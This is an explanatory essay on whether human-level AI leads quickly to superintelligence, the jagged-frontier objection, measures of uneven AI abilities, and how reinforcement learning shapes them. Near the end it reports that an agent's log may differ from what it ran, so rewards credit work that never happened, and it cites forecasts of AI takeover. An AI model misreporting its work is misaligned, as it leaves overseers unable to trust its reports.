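# Human-level AI, superintelligence and the jagged frontier objection

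## The question and the objection

According to a long-standing argument, an AI that matches human beings will be able to do AI research, will improve AI faster than people could, and will soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The jagged frontier objection is that AI does not approach human ability evenly. It is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. This unevenness, or jaggedness, makes it doubtful that AI will pass through a clear human-level moment or that a clear path leads from there to superintelligence.

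The underlying question is whether human-level AI is the step that matters most, and people ask it with two different concerns. Some want to know who will build superintelligence. If AI can do all of the research, it no longer needs human researchers to get there. Others care about the effects on everyone else. If human-level AI would already transform work, science and war, it matters less to them whether superintelligence arrives two years later or twenty. The two concerns can lead to different answers. AI might upend most office work while AI research still needs people at a few essential points, or it might take over research inside a few companies before most people's lives have changed much.

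The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *From AGI to ASI*, give one reason to think a great deal could change without superintelligence. They assume that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of four each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. AI's existing abilities would become a cheap commodity, even if the best systems never learned to do anything new.

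### What the terms mean

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across a stated range of tasks. The rule for judging a match also has to be stated, since people may judge by the AI's average performance, its weakest skill, or its performance in whole jobs. If the rule is whole jobs, an assistant that keeps an office's calendar, answers its mail and checks its expenses as well as a typical clerk is human-level at the clerk's job, however it would do on a physics exam. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

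A superintelligent system must excel across a wide range of tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it cannot draft a lease or plan a holiday. Writers disagree about how capable the system must be. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both standards are well above "better than the best humans", so two people who disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow human-level AI may only be using different definitions.

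Takeoff is the period from a stated early milestone, such as fully automated coding, to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Ordinary products have a faint version of this loop. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses web search as an example. If Google makes searching 10% faster and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. This loop is far too weak to notice, and it would become strong only if the product did most of the work of improving itself.

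Helen Toner gave an example of jaggedness in AI in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Leading models of the year before answered around half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but they struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. People have uneven skills too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) takes the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses as the baseline and counts a model as jagged only insofar as its pattern differs. By this measure, a model that was better than people at every task by the same margin would not be jagged at all.

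### The standard argument

In its usual form the argument has four steps:

1. AI reaches human level.
2. AI research is among the things that a human-level AI can do.
3. AI improves AI faster than people could, and each improved system speeds up the next round.
4. Superintelligence follows soon, and no human researcher is needed to bring it about.

The statistician I. J. Good published an early version of the superintelligence argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In a passage on Bookmate, Bostrom writes that Good may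 have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario, and quotes Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good's argument starts with a more advanced machine than the modern argument does, one already far ahead of people at everything, including machine design. He therefore didn't need to show that an AI roughly equal to people would be good at AI research. He also didn't think that machines and people had the same strengths. He is quoted on organism.earth as saying that the machine has the advantage in routine calculation "and man has the advantage in imagination".

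Chalmers added the earlier steps and split the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after; and superintelligence will follow soon after that. He based the second premise on how people improve technology. Whoever builds the first human-level AI by programming or machine learning can probably refine the same method and get something better. He stipulated that "soon" meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

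Progress could be much faster if AIs gain speed as well as intelligence. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as measured in the time researchers experience. Once the researchers are AIs, each doubling of speed halves the calendar time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits would stop the process well before infinity, but he sees little reason to think those limits are close to human ability.

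He thought the most crucial assumption was what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, AIs can keep designing better successors forever and still improve little overall. For example, if a gain of 10% in one generation leads to a gain of 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement is only about 21%.

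Bostrom turned the same worry into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention. Later the system would reach "crossover", the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one.

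*Superintelligence 6* reconstructs this reasoning line by line and finds it unconvincing. It identifies the most controversial step as the claim that a human-level system would either improve explosively at once or already be close to crossover. Bostrom also imagined that a human-level AI able to read very fast would learn a great deal quickly if it were let loose on the internet. A commenter on the guide asked why the system would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Large language models have since developed in that order. They absorbed enormous amounts of text while they were still well below people at much else, which leaves one less source of easy gains for a later takeoff.

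The argument continues in late 2026. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety now believe AI will automate most AI development within a few years, superintelligence will quickly follow, and it will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Some expect much of this even sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

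### The objection, step by step

"AI reaches human level" would describe an event with a date if an AI's skills all crossed the human line at about the same time, but jagged skills may cross it years apart. Genewein and colleagues accept that, since current models are already superhuman in many respects, the first AI to match the median human on most cognitive tasks will be superhuman at many of them from the start. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) ran into the same difficulty when he asked whether a model that Anthropic released in November 2026 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that people do on a computer. His answer was "almost". The gaps he found were no longer simple errors. When he had the model recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first attempt was accurate but joyless, and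 the second attempt was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he complained, but it had detected none of them itself.

A weakness of that kind could matter in research, where somebody has to notice that a result is dull or that an experiment has missed the point. The objection therefore bears on the claim that a human-level AI can do AI research, because an AI may do most research tasks superbly while people remain necessary for the rest. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would still do the essential work in between, which is hard to formalize, and would continue to limit the pace. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all of the code, but which still need engineers and ship new versions only moderately faster. He grants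 that this precedent doesn't guarantee the same for research, and it is weaker evidence if AI also learns to do the in-between work.

The step from better AI research to superintelligence, which by definition covers virtually every cognitive task, needs its own argument, as Chalmers pointed out in 2010. He restated the case for superintelligence without using the word "intelligence". In his version, *G* is an ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming might be one such ability. *H* is an ability that people care about, such as doing science or bringing about world peace. An explosion in *G* produces an explosion in *H* only if the two are suitably correlated, and whether they are is an open question for any given *H*.

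People's abilities tend to go together, and we easily take this for granted. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how poorly the assumption applies to AI, whose skill at one kind of problem may not predict its skill at a similar one. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that a few of the kiwis being counted were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current systems make far fewer mistakes of this sort, so the experiment shows that an AI's abilities can be uneven but not how uneven they are now.

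Defenders of the standard argument have good replies to some of this. Chalmers observed that the loop need not begin at human level. A system far below people overall would be enough if it could design a better system, which could design a better one in turn. If so, the missing human-level moment makes it hard to name a date, but it is much less of a problem for the claim that an explosion will happen. Chalmers also answered the point about the spread of abilities, arguing that an AI good at design need not be good at *H* itself if it can build another AI that is. An automated researcher that is bad at law could still build an AI that is an excellent lawyer. Toner describes this as a typical reason for expecting jaggedness to disappear, since AI that can do AI research could find and fix its own weaknesses, and she allows that people who think so may be right. The disagreement is then about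 whether AI can do all of AI research, or enough of it, and whether research alone can fix any weakness.

### From "jagged" to a forecast

Researchers noticed that AI's abilities were uneven long before they called them jagged. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines needed fairly little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception, which people manage without effort. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Morris and colleagues describe the same pattern in GPT-3, a 2020 language model that did well at complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

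The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment with management consultants that Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues published in 2023. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The experimenters called this a "jagged technological frontier". In Mollick's diagram, a smooth dashed line runs through tasks that seem about equally hard to people, while the frontier of what AI can do zigzags to either side. A consultant therefore could not judge by how hard a task felt whether AI would help with it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later helped popularize the term. By April 2025, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick was using "Jagged AGI" for models that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough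 that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them.

All of these uses describe AI as it was at the time. Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the word to make a claim about the future. She was speaking at a conference in Berkeley whose audience tended to expect very powerful AI quite soon, and many people she speaks to assume that AI's weak spots will disappear. Her clearest example of that assumption is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler, then extends the line upward to an automated AI researcher. A single line like this makes sense only if an AI's abilities improve together, as a child's roughly do.

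Toner proposed that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things, partly because some work is hard to check and some depends on the physical world. She compared the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will predictably even out in the end, but for a long time the box is full of swirls and hot spots, and the final average is a poor guide to the conditions around any one molecule. She would rather people asked which abilities will come first, how long the gaps between them will last, and how intensively anyone can use each one. She concluded, more tentatively, that teams of humans and AI may stay useful for quite a long time because people can cover for the AI where it is weak.

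She noted that lasting jaggedness is consistent with AI being very disruptive in the short run and becoming better than humans at most or all things in the long run. Her claim is about how and when AI will advance, so someone can accept all of it and still expect superintelligence. In their strongest arguments, skeptics do not dispute that AI is heading toward superintelligence. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, takes nearly the same position as she does. He thinks their arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that the world will change more gradually than believers in a fast takeoff expect.

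## How uneven AI abilities are

Checking whether AI's weak spots are disappearing requires measuring how the unevenness of its abilities changes over time. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of unevenness in January 2026. Their jaggedness index compares a model with people on several tasks and gives a single number for how much the results vary across them.

### The jaggedness index

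A score on a math contest means little next to a score on visual puzzles, so the method converts both to the same unit, the human standard deviation. This is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. For each task *i*:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average, σᵢ is the human standard deviation and C is a limit, such as 3. Results above C count as C, and results below −C count as −C. Without the limit, one extremely superhuman score would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could make the result infinite.

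The index *J* is the standard deviation of these converted scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

It runs from 0, for a model that is equally far above or below people at everything, up to C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American high-school math contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. People average 6.24 on the contest (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 points).

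| Model | Math score | Converted | Puzzle score | Converted | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's converted math score, for instance, is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two converted scores. That distance is about 3.01 for the older model and 1.81 for the newer one, so their indexes are 1.50 and 0.91. By this measure, Gemini became more capable and its abilities became more even.

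As Morris and colleagues say, the example is only an illustration, and its smoothing is partly due to the tests' maximum scores. A perfect score on the math contest is just 2.50 standard deviations above average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve there and much more on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.05 of the 1.80 points its predecessor had missed in math and 34 of the 59 percentage points it had missed on the puzzles, about 58% in each case. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would still have an index of 0.47, because a perfect puzzle score is only 1.57 standard deviations above average.

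The two human averages also come from different groups. Morris and colleagues treat the math contestants as experts, while the puzzle average comes from a more general sample. If the math comparison had used ordinary adults, both models would have ranked far higher in math, and the gap between each model's math and puzzle results would have been wider.

The limit C causes a more serious problem. Suppose that C is 3 and that a model's true scores on two tasks rise from 8 and −1 to 20 and 1. After clipping, the scores go from 3 and −1 to 3 and 1, so the index falls from 2 to 1 even though the true gap has grown from 9 to 19. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, which is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. This would make the limit easier to interpret, but the index would still not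 measure improvement beyond it. Someone who only wants to know where a model is unreliable may not care, since a calculator is no less useful for being far better than people at multiplication. But the omission matters a great deal for the argument about takeoff, because a skill that is already superhuman may keep speeding up research as it improves.

A model's performance can also vary between similar questions, which average scores hide. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a model's correct answer into a confident wrong one. A model that matched the human average on every test would have an index of 0 even if its users could never predict which questions it would get wrong.

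### A profile of ten abilities

Two tasks are too few to describe a mind or something like one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and full marks represent the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. Many of the test questions are easy for people, such as whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme.

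| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled between the two OpenAI models, but the ten scores did not become more even. Their standard deviation rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points. GPT-5 scored 10, the maximum, in mathematics but was still at the bottom of the scale in memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from one session to the next. Because of that maximum, any mathematical progress after GPT-5 would leave the score unchanged.

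Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI developers cover up some of these weaknesses with "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. The researchers expected rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Whether a workaround should count as an ability depends on the purpose of the profile. For predicting what AI will do in the world, a workaround that succeeds is as useful as the ability it replaces, and some workarounds now let AI complete long tasks. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step.

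The total score depends on how the abilities are weighted, and equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares fields by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human professional. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours can independently complete about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

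METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended these measurements to other fields using nine existing benchmarks. For most of them, METR combined published AI scores with measured or estimated human completion times and assumed that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Where it had only an overall score, it used the steepness of the curve from its software tasks. At that steepness, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles.

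In software, math contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for computer use (operating ordinary programs by clicking and typing) were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured by a different method, was improving much more slowly, with a doubling about every 20 months.

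Whether the gap between software and computer use is growing depends on how one measures it. Suppose that the time horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and that both double every four months. Two years later they are about 107 hours and 2 hours. The ratio is still fifty to one, and computer use is still a little under two years behind, but the difference has grown from 98 minutes to more than 100 hours. An optimist can therefore cite the same trend to argue that computer use will reach today's software level in two years as a skeptic can to argue that the gap has never been larger.

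METR calls the individual estimates noisy, and some low scores may have narrow causes. The paper introducing OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. The benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

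In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its software tasks and again found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, using its older estimates for the earliest models. METR still expects large differences between fields. It writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude.

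### How much the scores have in common

The strongest evidence against extreme unevenness is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ranked models on fewer than twenty benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

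Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, looked for the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best explains the differences between models. That combination accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Only one other pattern stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but comparatively poor at vision and advanced math. A colleague of the analyst recognized them as Anthropic's Claude models, which is where the title's "Claudiness" comes from.

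These results make some versions of the jagged frontier objection hard to believe. AI's abilities do not rise and fall independently, and someone who knows a new model's scores on five benchmarks can make a decent guess about a sixth. But a common factor among models doesn't show that any of them resembles a person. Suppose three successive models score 2, 3 and 4 human standard deviations above the human average in math, and 3, 2 and 1 below it in vision. Their math and vision scores are perfectly correlated, yet each model is 5 standard deviations better at math than at vision. With a high enough limit, each has a jaggedness index of 2.5.

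Epoch AI points out that the wide range of models also inflates the correlations. Some of its data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost every task. A common factor could also arise simply because developers work on every popular skill at once.

Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into a capabilities index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The index summarizes test results well but is a much weaker guide to whether a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

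### The profile at the end of 2026

AI's most striking strength is in mathematics, and it developed within a single year. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt rated the models of the time as able to solve problems at about contest level, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

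OpenAI's unreleased model Astra solved ten more open mathematics problems in August. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said then that the company had also tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier-Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

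On October 6 it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method exists. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.

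On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

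For AI, finding a proof and explaining it have turned out to be very different skills. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A human mathematician who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly be able to explain the main idea to a colleague.

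Results from ordinary paid work are much less impressive. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, about twice the score of any other model in its table.

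That is closer to human performance than it may appear. If two equally good professionals each did every project, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, but not every time, so an AI as good as a professional could score well below 100%. The average could also hide whole types of project at which the AI always fails, whereas a professional who takes on such work rarely fails at it completely.

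Models also differ in how often they guess when they do not know a fact. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knew 60 answers out of 100 would give about 24 false answers at a rate of 59%, and one or two at a rate of 4%.

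The difference suggests that frequent guessing is a weakness of particular models rather than of AI in general. The same is true of other weak spots, so the shape of the frontier depends on whether one follows a single model or takes the best model at each task. Taking the best model at each task always gives a frontier at least as high, and someone who can switch between models has fewer weaknesses to work around.

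### Whether the low points are catching up

AI has improved quickly at some of the tasks it was worst at. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions. People scored 100% and leading models less than 1%, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 99.9%, so a weakness that had looked fundamental in the spring no longer showed up on the test. Part of the increase came from a change in the setup. MindStudio notes that Astra used an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not.

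AI models have improved nearly as much at using computers. The best score on the original OSWorld benchmark rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, compared with 72% for people, according to TinyFish (2026), which draws on Stanford's AI Index. Developers have since moved to newer versions of the test, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1. It also scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test where Anthropic lists no other model above 40%. Models had improved less at some other tasks that people find easy. In the AI Index, a leading model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

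It is harder to say whether AI's weakest abilities are improving faster than its strongest. They clearly are on tests with a human baseline and a maximum score, because the strongest abilities are already close to that maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems, so no later model can improve on it by more than two points. That scale doesn't capture the progress from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis in ten months, and there is no agreed way to compare that progress with learning to use a mouse. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that AI is quickly catching up in many of the areas where it was worse than people, while its lead in its best subjects grows by an amount that nobody has measured.

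The weaknesses people track are also a biased sample. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Models have probably improved faster on weaknesses measured by popular tests than on other weaknesses. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. It reported a substantial step forward specifically "on verifiable tasks", those whose results a computer can check easily, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

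Long-term memory storage is the clearest example of a weakness that did not improve. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025 both scored 0 for it, while the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10. In August 2026 their website still listed only those two models, so the results there don't show whether memory has improved since.

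## Why training makes AI strong at some tasks and weak at others

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. Pretraining on text gives it broad knowledge and some skill at nearly everything people write about. Reinforcement learning then makes it much better at certain kinds of tasks, especially those where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Much of the unevenness in AI's abilities comes from the second stage.

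### From predicting text to solving problems

During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.61 for a probability of 1%. To keep its penalties low over trillions of tokens, a model needs grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument, because these all help predict what people write.

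In reinforcement learning, the model gets a problem instead of a text to continue. It writes out a chain of thought that ends in an answer, as Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. If the answer is right, the software makes similar chains of thought more likely in the future, and if it is wrong, less likely. For a math problem *x* with a known answer *a(x)*, the reward for a response *y* is simple:

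r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches a(x), and 0 otherwise

In one common version, the model tries each problem several times and the software compares each attempt's reward with the average. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve and a way to score every attempt.

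This kind of training doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve the problems. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that it became the standard new stage in 2025 and that models learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps.

Toner points out that human graders would severely limit the number of attempts a model could make in training, because they are slow and expensive, and harder tasks require specialists. When a program does the grading, the main limit is computing power, which the leading companies have plenty of. Math and coding suit automatic grading better than almost anything else people do.

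### Where the reward comes from

Suppose a model has to write a program that converts dates from one calendar to another, and the task comes with 200 tests. A computer can run them all in a few seconds. The result is the same every time, and the tests cannot be "flattered", as the training handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. The model can make a thousand attempts in a morning.

Toner's contrasting example is planning a child's summer. Parents choose among sleepaway, week-long and day camps, some accredited and some not. The child's friends are going to some of them, and there may be two more children to place. None of this is intellectually hard. A computer could check that no two camps overlap and that the total cost is within budget, but the parents will learn only in August whether it was a good summer. They get one result a year and never find out how the other plans would have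 gone.

Whether a task is easy to check is separate from whether it has a definite answer. Toner gives the example of whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance. This question has a definite answer, but finding it may take a laboratory experiment. The task of writing a poem that meets formal constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check the constraints immediately.

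For work that no program can check, developers can train a second model on human preferences to score the answers. They can also have a model judge each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which adds the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. A rubric for the summer plan might give 5 points for having no overlaps, 3 for staying within budget and 2 for including a friend, and deduct 4 for listing a camp that doesn't exist. A plan that stays within budget and has no overlaps, but leaves out the friend and lists a nonexistent camp, would score (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4.

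The same paper concludes that training can work even when the judge makes mistakes, though it did not investigate which mistakes do harm. Scattered errors may largely cancel out over many attempts, but a consistent bias would push the model in the wrong direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf AI judges consistently underrated expert human prose relative to fluent AI prose, so a model trained on their scores would learn to write worse.

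Automatic tests also miss some flaws, because a test suite rewards only what its author thought to test, and that rarely includes readability. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark, and would have rejected many of them. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on what AI can do, and thinks human feedback might help.

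Long tasks are also harder to train on, because a single success or failure at the end of several days' work gives little information about which steps were good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that rewards this sparse can make training stall or collapse. It also describes how an agent's log may differ from what the agent ran. A reward based on the log can then credit work that never happened.

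### How far skills spread

Reinforcement learning can also improve tasks it doesn't reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of the same small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. The scores below are percentages. The conversation score is the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to those of a reference model, after a correction for length.

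| Training after pretraining | Math (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math problems, answers checked by a rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math problems, scored by a learned judge | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, scored by a learned judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on math raised the coding score by more than 24 points, even though the math problems involved almost no programming. It also raised the conversation score, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. Training on more checkable questions did not help conversation further, since another model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, scored 30.3.

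Surprisingly, training on conversation improved math almost as much as training on math did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good learned judge may already favor correct reasoning. Training on verifiable tasks kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. The models were small, and AI judges were used both to train and to grade conversation, so the last column may partly measure how well a model learned to score highly with those judges. Still, the experiment suggests that models need fuzzy rewards to learn fuzzy skills, and that such rewards can work.

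### Context, adversaries, physical work and relationships

Toner named four other reasons to expect jaggedness to last. More training or better tools could help with each, some more than others.

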